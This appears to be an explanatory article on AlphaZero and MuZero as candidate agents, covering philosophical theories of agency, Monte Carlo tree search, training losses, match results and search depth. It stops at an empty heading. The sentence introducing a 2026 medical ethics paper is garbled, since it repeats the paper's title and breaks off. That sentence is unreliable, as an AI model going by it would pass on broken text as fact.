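# AlphaZero and MuZero as agents: deep planning in closed worlds

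## AlphaZero, MuZero and the idea of an agency profile

AlphaZero and MuZero are computer programs that play games. DeepMind, the London laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, presented AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which a captured piece changes sides and can return to the board. MuZero plays the same three games and 57 video games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Both programs are stronger than any human at the board games. They choose moves by lookahead, working out what could follow from an action before taking it.

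AI researchers routinely call programs like AlphaZero and MuZero agents. Philosophers use the word more carefully, and they disagree about what it takes to be an agent. The two programs are a useful case for that dispute because they are so good at planning, an ability usually associated with agents. Whether they also have other features of agents, such as goals of their own, is a separate question.

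### What the programs are and what DeepMind gave them

AlphaZero comes from a line of Go programs. AlphaGo, which learned partly from the games of human professionals, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero then learned Go without human games, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied its method to chess and shogi. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the final matches. The program played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. All the opponents were programs because programs had already overtaken the best human players in all three games.

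AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes a board position as input and produces a policy and a value. The policy is a set of probabilities, one per move, that estimate how promising each move is before any search. The value is a single number that estimates how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. AlphaZero uses both to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations before a move is chosen, so the move it plays may differ from the one its policy favours.

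AlphaZero starts with random parameters, so its first games are random too. It learns by self-play, playing both sides of millions of games, which are its only training data. After each batch of positions, the training procedure shifts the value towards the game's actual result and the policy towards the moves the search explored most. In the 2017 experiments, training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games.

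AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical signal called the reward. The objective is the quantity that training and search are designed to increase. AlphaZero's objective is only the result of the game, so it gets no reward for capturing pieces or winning quickly.

DeepMind describes AlphaZero as self-taught, which is fair as long as one remembers that it was given the rules of each game. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built in. The program uses its perfect knowledge of the rules during the search to work out the position after each move, recognise when a game is over and score it. The rules also shape the format of the network's input and output, and the typical number of legal moves in a game sets how much random exploration the program does. The designers left out features that traditional chess programs depend on, such as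 opening books, tables of solved endgames and hand-tuned piece values.

MuZero also does without most of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced AlphaZero's built-in simulator of the game with a learned model. For an imagined action, the model predicts the reward, and then the policy and value of the situation that would follow. It is trained only to get these three quantities right, not to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero receives observations (recent board positions, or the last 32 screen images and actions in an Atari game), rewards (points in Atari games, the final result in board games) and a list of the legal moves in the current position. Inside the search it has no such list and could in principle imagine an illegal move, but the network soon learns not to predict moves that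 never occur in its training games.

*MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents the program as mastering games without being told the rules. This is accurate for the future positions it imagines but slightly overstated for the current one, where it is given a list of legal moves, which is part of the rules. The designers also drew on their own knowledge of chess when they extended the program's memory from eight past positions to 100, because whether a game is drawn can depend on what happened many moves earlier. These qualifications are small. Given far less information than AlphaZero, MuZero matched it at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On the Atari games its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of human testers.

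AlphaZero and MuZero are names for methods more than for single players. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for every game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. So the candidate for agency is always one trained network, with its search, playing one game. Each game is also a closed world, meaning that its rules fix every possible state, action and outcome in advance, whether or not the program knows the rules.

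### Why philosophers disagree about agents

Most philosophers would accept that an agent acts, rather than merely having things happen to it. It is harder to say what turns a movement into an action. The view associated with Donald Davidson, long the standard one, is that an action is something the agent does intentionally and for reasons, and that the right beliefs and desires must cause it in the right way. For example, someone reaches for a cup because they want coffee and believe there is coffee in it. Even supporters of this view disagree about its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers of action no longer think intentions reduce to beliefs and desires, partly because intentions seem to play a distinct role in long-term planning.

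Other theories have much weaker requirements for agency. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Davidson's narrow notion with a broad one on which even a living cell is an agent, because it is distinct from its surroundings and regulates its exchanges with them according to its own norms. Longin thinks neither notion is useful for sorting AI systems. The narrow one excludes them all, since none has intentional states that arise from the system itself, and the broad one includes them all, since each is distinguishable from its environment, acts on it and has a goal in its program.

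The second half of that argument looks weaker than the first. As Longin states it, the condition on norms requires a system to generate its own, and a goal that a programmer wrote in does not obviously qualify. The theorists who proposed the broad notion were also doubtful about extending it to machines. But Longin's practical point still holds. A yes-or-no definition puts a robot vacuum cleaner and a large language model in the same category and doesn't describe how they differ.

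Computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of an agent either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven from the field. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 definition covers anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which seems to include a thermostat. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1997 definition requires the system to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Michael Wooldridge's, from 1999, requires it to act so as to meet its "design objectives". If a program's makers decide what counts as winning, that supports calling it an agent under Wooldridge's definition but counts against it under Franklin and Graesser's.

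### One scale or a profile

Longin's remedy is to treat agency as a matter of degree. The broad notion sits at the bottom of a scale and the narrow notion at the top, with other sets of criteria in between. One candidate for a middle step is the ability to keep track of what others have and have not seen. Young children and some primates can do this, on some accounts without any grasp of beliefs as such. Such a scale is attractive because it always settles which of two systems is more of an agent.

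But it gives a sensible answer only if the relevant capacities tend to appear in the same order. They more or less do in animals. A scrub jay that plans for tomorrow also feeds itself, moves about and avoids danger. Engineers don't have to add capacities in that order, so a machine may have an advanced capacity while lacking one that any bacterium has.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) instead proposes an agency profile, which describes a system by its separate scores on several dimensions. System A has more agency than system B only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If A leads on one dimension and B on another, the question of which is more of an agent has no overall answer, and Dung sees no reason to insist on one. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, illustrates why the separate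 scores are worth keeping. On Dung's account, such a person scores high on every dimension except the ability to affect the world directly, and an average would obscure that difference.

The idea has started to travel. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a 2026 paper on medical ethics, *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026)

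One paper draws on Dung's profile and discusses it alongside "agenticness", a word for a system's place on a single spectrum. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both allow for degrees, but two systems at the same point on a spectrum may have almost nothing in common.

A drawback of a profile is that someone has to choose its dimensions. Dung defends the choice because it is useful and because earlier theories had already tied each dimension to agency. Dung leaves open whether the resulting profile captures what agency really is or is just a convenient tool.

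### Dung's five dimensions

Goal-directedness is the most basic of the five. A system is minimally goal-directed if it heads for certain states in many different situations and acts to maintain them when disturbed. Dung uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, by which a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. No deeper inner state is necessary. A bacterium that avoids noxious chemicals passes this test, but a pocket calculator fails because saying it wants to calculate correctly adds nothing to a description of what it does.

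The high level depends on how the behaviour comes about. In goal-directed control, a system represents what each action would lead to and, separately, how good each outcome is. It combines these to choose the action *a* with the highest expected value, which is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*) over all outcomes *o*. In habitual control, the system stores a value for the action itself, built up from past success, without representing the outcome that made it worthwhile. Psychologists tell the two apart by making the outcome unpleasant, such as a food that a rat has been working for. A rat under goal-directed control stops working for the food at once, while a rat acting from habit carries on for a time.

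Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else's deliberate intervention. A minimally autonomous system can start itself, as an animal can and a television cannot. Dung says ChatGPT fails this test because it acts only when someone prompts it. A highly autonomous system, such as a cat, also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer put in, to the point where it can develop behaviour and goals that nobody intended. Treating autonomy as one dimension is somewhat awkward, because a system can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, a program that learned everything it knows but sits idle until someone starts it has no obvious place on the scale.

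Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly. A system that only presents information for a human to act on does not reach the minimal level. Efficacy is low when the system controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and corrects it. Dung also rates the efficacy of video-game programs as low because their environment is only virtual. Efficacy is high when the system acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring.

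Dung uses "planning" to cover both making interdependent decisions over time to reach a goal and making long-term predictions. The minimal level is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that the system has learned to pursue something because it makes a later reward possible. A hard-wired sequence does not count, even if it looks sophisticated. Higher levels require coherent plans over increasingly long periods, and Dung expects these to go with general intelligence.

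Intentionality is the capacity to act for reasons, which is central to Davidson's account. Dung sets out a minimal level less clearly for this dimension than for the others. Dung considers it enough for intentional agency that an agent has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them as a result, but leaves open whether this is also necessary. Humans have this capacity, and some intelligent animals may. Dung does not define this or any other dimension in terms of consciousness.

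Dung holds that a system needs minimal goal-directedness to score above zero on anything else. Planning and intentionality require it because plans and reasons have to connect to goals. The case for autonomy and efficacy is harder to make. A robot that moved at random could keep going unaided and knock things over, and Dung concedes that, strictly speaking, it would behave autonomously and efficaciously. Dung replies that such behaviour has no systematic purpose, and that real independence arguably means pursuing goals of one's own. This is a judgement about which systems to call agents, and a reader could reject it without contradiction.

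Apart from this precondition, Dung treats the other four dimensions as conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any combination of them and low on the rest.

### Chai and Railton's seven capacities

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, divide the subject differently. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, also reject a single ranking and speak of "agential profiles". Their profile has seven capacities:

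1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals or values, and using internal resources in pursuit of them.
3. Expectation: combining representation and goals to assign expected values to possible actions.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
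5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when outcomes differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva has a low agency profile. It swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle, but it cannot plan.

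Several of Dung's distinctions reappear here under different headings. Expectation and decision-making together are close to Dung's goal-directed control, and learning, which Dung includes in autonomy, is listed separately. Efficacy has no separate entry, and neither does acting for reasons, although Chai and Railton mention self-reflection and regulation by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The choice of dimensions affects what a profile can show. For example, a profile that includes generality can show that a shogi network cannot play Go.

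A deeper difference is that Dung's dimensions can vary independently, apart from the one precondition, whereas Chai and Railton describe capacities that build on one another and work together. In their account, expectation needs representation and goals, and autonomy is the independent exercise of all the other capacities. They cite AlphaZero as a case in which learning, agency and autonomy reinforced one another, since its play improved as its developers removed human input. They also observe that people still specify the goals of most AI systems, whereas humans and other natural agents revise their own.

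AlphaZero and MuZero bear on the difference between conceptual independence and dissociation. Two capacities are conceptually independent if one can describe a system that has one but not the other without contradiction. A dissociation is an actual case of such a system, and it is stronger evidence that the capacities are separable. Both programs score very high on planning. What does that imply about their goals, autonomy, effect on the world and reasons?

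## How the two programs look ahead

AlphaZero and MuZero plan with a single procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, which they run before every move. The search builds a tree from the current position, in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. A simulation is one pass from the current position down to a position that is not yet in the tree, and back up, so each simulation normally adds one position. In their training games at chess, shogi and Go, both programs ran 800 simulations per move. MuZero ran 50 per move on the Atari games, where a player has at most 18 actions.

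Eight hundred positions are too few to cover every move and reply in a typical chess position, where around 30 legal moves per turn give about 900 combinations. The search therefore has to use its simulations on the continuations that matter, and most of its design concerns how it picks them.

### One simulation, step by step

For every move *a* from every position *s* in the tree, the search stores three numbers:

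- *N*(*s*, *a*), the visit count, is the number of simulations that have gone through the move.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average value, is the mean of the evaluations those simulations brought back.
- *P*(*s*, *a*), the prior, is the probability that the network's policy gives the move.

A simulation begins with selection. Starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest score, does the same in the next position, and continues until it leaves the tree. The score of a move is

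*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

where *N*(*s*) is the total number of visits to all the moves from *s*, and *c* is the exploration constant, which sets how much the second term counts.

The *Q* term favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus, which is large when the policy rates a move highly but the search has rarely tried it. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus by increasing the denominator. Visits to other moves raise √*N*(*s*), so the bonus of a neglected move slowly grows. The search therefore concentrates on the moves that look best but never rules out any move whose prior is above zero.

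In DeepMind's programs *c* is not quite constant. Schrittwieser and colleagues define it as

*c* = 1.25 + log((*N*(*s*) + 19,653) / 19,652)

The exploration coefficient rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 after 800 visits, but it reaches about 5.2 after a million, so very long searches give more weight to exploration. The usual formula for tree search has no prior, and its bonus is a constant times √(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)), which treats all untried moves alike. Straka (2024), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, a lecture at Charles University in Prague, points out that DeepMind's papers never explain why they changed the formula and include no experiments to support the two constants in the new one. The prior clearly helps by giving the search a sensible place to start, but the exact form of the rest seems to come more from engineering judgement than from theory.

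The next step is expansion. When the selected move leads to a position outside the tree, the search adds that position and the network evaluates it, producing a policy and a value. The policy supplies the priors for the moves available there, and each move starts with no visits. If the game is already over in the new position, AlphaZero uses the actual result instead of the network's output.

The last step is backup. The search carries the new value back along the path it took, adding one to each move's visit count and recalculating the move's average value. In a two-player game the value changes sign at each level, because a position worth 0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other. Selection then favours the best moves for whichever player is to move. In effect, the search models the opponent as playing as well as the program.

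The name "Monte Carlo" refers to a random step that AlphaZero does not use. Older versions of the method, which *Learning to Play* dates to 2006, evaluated a new position by playing sample games from it to the end and recording who won. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead. During self-play, the program still adds some randomness by mixing noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25%. As a result, the training games include moves that the policy alone would have neglected.

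### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations are finished, the program chooses by visit count. It converts the counts at the current position into probabilities:

π(*a*) = *N*(*a*)^(1/τ) / Σ *N*(*b*)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all available moves *b*. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most-visited move. At τ = 1, a move with half of the visits has a probability of one half. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the most-visited move approaches one.

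In self-play, AlphaZero samples its first 30 moves from these probabilities, which keeps the games varied, and then always plays the most-visited move. In the 2017 matches, it played the most-visited move throughout. When training on Atari games, MuZero samples every move, with a temperature that drops from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 over the course of training.

Choosing the move with the most visits is more reliable than choosing the one with the highest average value, because a single wrong estimate can give a move with only one or two visits a high average. A move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search evaluates it further.

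*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) shows how such a search developed in a game against Stockfish, with snapshots of the tree after 100 simulations, 1,000 and so on, up to a million. AlphaZero, playing White, considered advancing a pawn to c6 on its 30th move but played another pawn move, d5. At the speed it reached in that match, around 60,000 positions per second, a million simulations would take about 17 seconds.

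### A worked example

Suppose the program has only two legal moves, A and B, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. The exploration constant stays at 1.25, as in the simplified formula in the *Alphazero Primer* from Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), a chess engine that uses AlphaZero's method. Unvisited moves have a value of 0, and ties go to the move with the higher prior. All values are from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

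The network gives the position after A a value of 0.2, so A looks promising at first. But the opponent has a strong reply, and every later simulation through A finds it and brings back −0.6. Every simulation through B brings back 0.1. Multiplying the constant by each prior gives 0.875 for A and 0.375 for B, and the first four visits go as follows:

1. There are no visits yet, so √0 = 0 and neither move gets a bonus. Both score 0, and A wins the tie. The simulation brings back 0.2.
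2. A scores 0.2 + 0.875 × √1 / 2 = 0.6375. B scores 0 + 0.375 × √1 / 1 = 0.375. The search visits A again and gets −0.6, which lowers A's average to (0.2 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.2.
3. A scores −0.2 + 0.875 × √2 / 3 = 0.212. B scores 0 + 0.375 × √2 / 1 = 0.530. The search tries B for the first time and gets 0.1.
4. A scores −0.2 + 0.875 × √3 / 3 = 0.305. B scores 0.1 + 0.375 × √3 / 2 = 0.425. The search visits B again, and its average stays at 0.1.

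On the fifth visit, A again scores slightly higher than B, 0.383 to 0.350, because its high prior has kept its bonus large even though its average is much worse. The visit returns another −0.6 and lowers A's average to −0.333. The last three visits go to B, which finishes with five visits to A's three. The program plays B, although its policy gave A more than twice B's prior probability.

The network's parameters are fixed during the search, so it would still give 0.2 to the position after A. The correction comes entirely from applying the same network one move further ahead.

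The example depends on the value scale and on the value given to unvisited moves, both of which differ between programs. According to Lc0's primer, AlphaZero values an unvisited move at 0, which means a draw on a scale from −1 to 1. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, uses a scale from 0 to 1, so an unvisited move counts as a loss. With the example's values converted to that scale, the search would not try B until the fifth visit. Lc0 values an unvisited move at the average value of the current position minus an amount that grows as the search covers more of the moves the policy favours. Its developers reason that moves the search has not yet reached are probably worse than those it has.

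Real engines run several simulations at once, because modern chips are efficient only when they evaluate many positions together. If these simulations all started from the same numbers, they would follow the same path. To prevent this, engines usually record a temporary loss along each path until its result arrives, which pushes the next simulation toward a different path.

### Averages instead of best replies

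Stockfish and most other strong chess programs before AlphaZero used a different method, alpha-beta search. It assumes that each side picks its best move and values a position by the line that results, a rule called minimax. It saves time by skipping any branch it can prove will not affect the answer. In the worked example, minimax would value the position at 0.1 as soon as it had seen the reply to A, because the player can choose B. The average over all eight visits is lower, at −0.0625, because three of them went to a bad move.

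Averaging therefore reacts more slowly than minimax, but it copes better with errors. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network's evaluations will sometimes be badly wrong, and that minimax carries the largest errors up to the current position, while averaging over many positions tends to cancel them out. The slow reaction also matters less as the search goes on, because once the search has found the better move, most new visits go to that move and the average moves towards its value.

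### How the search and the network train each other

Search makes the network's judgement better, and AlphaZero's training uses that fact. At each position in a self-play game the network supplies a policy **p** and a value *v*. The search starts from these and produces the probabilities **π**, which usually favour better moves than **p** does. When the game ends, its result *z* is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to reduce the loss

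*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The loss is a measure of error, and it has three parts. The term (*z* − *v*)² is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual result. If the network valued a position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.9², or 0.81. The term −**π** · log **p** is smallest when the policy matches the search. In the worked example the search gave A and B probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625, while the policy gave them 0.7 and 0.3, and this term comes to 0.89. It would fall to 0.66, its minimum, if the policy copied the search exactly. The term *c*‖θ‖² penalises large parameters, which helps to stop the network from fitting accidents in its training data. (This *c* has nothing to do with the exploration constant.)

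After training on these positions, the network's policy is closer to what the search found. The next search starts from this improved policy, so it runs fewer simulations on bad moves and can look further along the good ones. This produces better probabilities for the network to imitate. Straka describes the aim as a fixed point, where the network already gives the same answer as the search.

Using the policy without search resembles habitual control, while search is closer to goal-directed control. Training stores the results of past searches as preferences in the policy, so a fully trained policy reflects a lot of lookahead even when no search is running.

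If the program learned only from its own search, it could start making confident but wrong predictions. Training the value to match the game's result prevents this, because the result comes from outside the network. Even so, training is not guaranteed to improve the program every round. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this type of search approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but 800 simulations are far from that.

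The evidence that the loop works comes from experiments. Silver and colleagues found that separate training runs reached similar strength. In chess AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and in shogi it overtook Elmo after two. In Go it took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero runs this loop more simply than AlphaGo Zero did. In AlphaGo Zero, a newly trained network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of the games in a test match. AlphaZero drops the test and always generates games with its latest network. It also predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in a draw.

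### MuZero's learned model

The learned model that MuZero uses in place of the rules consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function *h* turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a large array of numbers: *s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ).
- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and produces a predicted reward and the next hidden state: *r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ).
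- The prediction function *f* produces a policy and a value from a hidden state: **p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ).

*t* counts real moves and *k* counts hypothetical ones. MuZero applies *h* once, to the current position. Each simulation follows the tree down as before, calls *g* once to predict the result of the new move, and calls *f* once to evaluate that result.

MuZero's learned model replaces the rules in three places:

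| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions: where a move leads | The rules give the exact next position | *g* predicts the next hidden state |
| Available moves | The rules remove illegal moves everywhere in the tree | The game supplies the legal moves for the current position only, and inside the tree the policy has learned to give illegal moves very low probabilities |
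| Endings | The rules stop the search at a finished game and supply the result | The search can continue past the end, and the network has to keep predicting the same result |

When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, it passes the actual result back up the tree. MuZero's search has only estimates, even for positions where the game is over. To make these estimates reliable, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network to treat a finished game as a state that never changes, whatever moves the search tries next.

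The search needed two changes for Atari. Points arrive throughout a video game, so the backup step adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at its end. Each step of delay multiplies a point's weight by 0.997, so a point about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Atari scores also have no fixed upper limit, and a *Q* of several thousand would make the exploration bonus negligible. MuZero therefore rescales *Q* so that the lowest value in the current tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If those values are 200 and 1,000, a move worth 600 becomes 0.5.

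To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a stored game and replays it in imagination. It applies *h* to the observations at some moment *t*, and then applies *g* to the actions that the program really took over the next five steps. At each step it compares its predictions with what it recorded in the game. The loss adds up the errors:

*l*ₜ(θ) = Σₖ [ *l*ʳ(*u*ₜ₊ₖ, *r*ₜᵏ) + *l*ᵛ(*z*ₜ₊ₖ, *v*ₜᵏ) + *l*ᵖ(**π**ₜ₊ₖ, **p**ₜᵏ) ] + *c*‖θ‖²

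The sum runs from *k* = 0 to 5. The three terms in the brackets measure the errors in reward, value and policy, where *u* is the reward the program actually received and **π** is again the output of the search. In board games *z* is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last for half an hour, so MuZero does not wait for the end. It adds up the actual rewards over the next *n* steps and then adds the search's own estimate of what will follow:

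*z*ₜ = *u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*u*ₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*u*ₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

where γ is the factor of 0.997 and ν is the value that the search estimated at that later point.

Since the loss depends only on rewards, values and policies, the hidden state need not match the real board or screen. For example, the hidden state for an Atari game could leave out the colour of the background. Planning with the model only has to give the same rewards and values as planning in the real game, a property researchers call value equivalence. Earlier learned models usually tried to predict every pixel on the screen, and Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that this took up most of the models' capacity with irrelevant detail.

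MuZero's search tree is harder to interpret than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's tree contains chess positions that a person can set up on a board and inspect, while MuZero's contains arrays of numbers that encode whatever information proved useful in training. Later researchers have tested how reliable planning with these arrays is, especially for moves unlike those in the training games.

### AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish

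DeepMind first tested AlphaZero's chess in a 100-game match against Stockfish, which it reported in December 2017. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72. In 100-game matches, it also beat Elmo at shogi by 90 wins to 8, with two draws, and AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 to 40.

The search speeds drew as much attention as the score. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. In shogi, AlphaZero examined 40,000 and Elmo 35 million. Silver and colleagues attribute the result to the network focusing on the most promising lines, which they call "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search". AlphaZero still searches far more than a human does. A DeepMind graphic from the following year shows a human grandmaster considering hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and the best conventional engines tens of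 millions.

Positions per second is also a poor measure of computation. Each of AlphaZero's evaluations is a pass through a large neural network, while Stockfish's evaluation at the time was a quick weighted sum of features such as material and king safety. AlphaZero also ran on four of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. AlphaZero chose its positions far more selectively, but it did not necessarily do less computing.

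Critics argued that the match had been unfair to Stockfish. The chess site chess24 lists three complaints. The first is that DeepMind gave Stockfish only one gigabyte of hash memory, which was too little. Hash memory stores positions the program has already analysed, to avoid repeating work. The second is that Stockfish ran on an unusual number of processor cores. The third is that both programs had a fixed minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and use it on hard ones.

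The 1,000-game match in the 2018 *Science* paper addressed most of the objections to the 2017 match conditions. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship it had won. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won clearly, but its share of the points, counting a draw as half a point, fell from 64% in 2017 to 57%. Some of the original margin may therefore have come from the match conditions, although longer thinking time could also have produced more draws.

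Silver and colleagues ran further matches to check that the result did not depend on one set-up. AlphaZero won when games began from common human openings and from the openings used in the 2016 championship. It also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018. AlphaZero still won the match when Stockfish had a strong opening book, a store of prepared first moves. But the chess.com article *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reported that Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White. The book probably explains only part of that. DeepMind had added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeating games, and its researchers say this also caused some losses.

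AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of its opponent's thinking time and searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it won 46% of their shogi games.

The *Science* paper concludes that these results call into question the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results do not show that Monte Carlo tree search is better, because the matches compared whole programs that differed in how they evaluated positions as well as in how they searched. Stockfish's later development supports this caution. Since 2020 it has used its own neural network to evaluate positions, and it has kept its alpha-beta search.

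AlphaZero's published results do not show how it would rank among the chess engines of 2026. The most recent opponent in those matches was a version of Stockfish that is now almost nine years old and predates Stockfish's adoption of a neural network. Lc0 still uses AlphaZero's method, but its developers replaced AlphaZero's type of network with a transformer, the design behind large language models. Lc0's network also predicts separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, while AlphaZero's gives a single value.

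### MuZero's results in Go and Atari

DeepMind compared MuZero with AlphaZero, giving both programs 800 simulations per move. MuZero gained its slight lead in Go with a smaller network, which used 16 processing blocks per evaluation to AlphaZero's 20. AlphaZero evaluates each new board from scratch. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's hidden states may carry forward some of the analysis from earlier in the tree, so that each further step deepens the analysis of the position, but they did not test this directly.

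On Atari, the strongest earlier programs learned directly which actions tended to raise the score, without planning. MuZero beat the best of them, R2D2, in 42 of the 57 games. Its median score was 2,041% of the human testers' level, only slightly above R2D2's 1,921%. The gap in mean scores was larger, 4,999% to 4,025%, but a few games with enormous scores can dominate a mean. MuZero improved more clearly on earlier programs that planned with a learned model, beating the best of those, SimPLe, in every game.

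MuZero reached these scores after training on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. DeepMind also built a version that needs less data, MuZero Reanalyze, which searches old games again with the latest network to produce new training targets. With 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, it reached a median of 731%. The best earlier program with the same amount of data, LASER, reached 431%.

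## How deep the search goes and how much it contributes

When people say that AlphaZero and MuZero plan deeply, they could mean any of three quantities:

- Search depth is the number of moves between the current position and the positions the search evaluates.
- The value horizon is how far into the future the network's value estimate reaches.
- The search contribution is how much playing strength the program loses when it plays without search.

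How deep a program searches, how far ahead it takes into account, and how much the search contributes can vary separately. A search only two moves deep still takes the end of the game into account if the network can predict the result from the positions the search reaches. A much deeper search contributes nothing if the policy would have picked the same move without it.

### How far down the tree the search reaches

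Search depth varies in both AlphaZero and MuZero. Each simulation adds about one position to the tree, so the search goes deeper when it concentrates on fewer moves. If it explored *b* moves in every position, filling the tree to depth *d* would take *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ simulations. With three moves per position, 800 simulations would fill five levels and more than half of the sixth. A hundred times as many would add only about four more levels, because each level is three times as large as the last. Real trees are less regular, and the most promising lines run much deeper than the rest.

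MuZero's model may also be less accurate in deep searches, because it is trained on only five imagined steps at a time and any longer sequence goes beyond that range. A supplementary figure by Schrittwieser and colleagues plots the median and spread of search depths in Go and Atari, with a line marking five steps. By the arithmetic above, an 800-simulation search that considers about three moves per position already goes deeper than five steps.

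In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained programs up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches in training. MuZero kept improving and matched AlphaZero at the same thinking times, although AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules. This suggests that the model's predictions were still useful after five steps, since otherwise MuZero should have fallen behind as the searches grew.

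The results were different in Atari, where MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move. Its scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined a little in the longest searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without any search.

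A step also means something different in Atari than in Go. In Atari, MuZero chooses an action every four frames, and the console shows 60 frames per second, so five steps cover a third of a second. Five moves in Go can settle a local fight.

### How far ahead the value reaches

In board games, AlphaZero and MuZero train their value estimate to predict the final result. If a chess game has 40 moves left, the value estimates the outcome 40 moves later, so a search of any depth compares estimates of how the game will end. But the value is a single number, so it can be right about who will win without specifying any sequence of moves that leads there.

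The horizon in Atari is less definite. The training target counts ten steps of real rewards, then uses the search's own estimate for the rewards after that. Because earlier training shaped that estimate in the same way, information about later rewards can travel back ten steps at a time. The discount on later points sets a practical limit. A point about 15 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a point one minute away counts about 7% as much.

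The value estimate can also only predict rewards that the program has come across. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to take a long series of correct actions before scoring any points. MuZero scored 0, while the human testers averaged 4,753. More simulations would probably not have helped, because the model had almost no rewards to learn from in training.

### Playing without search

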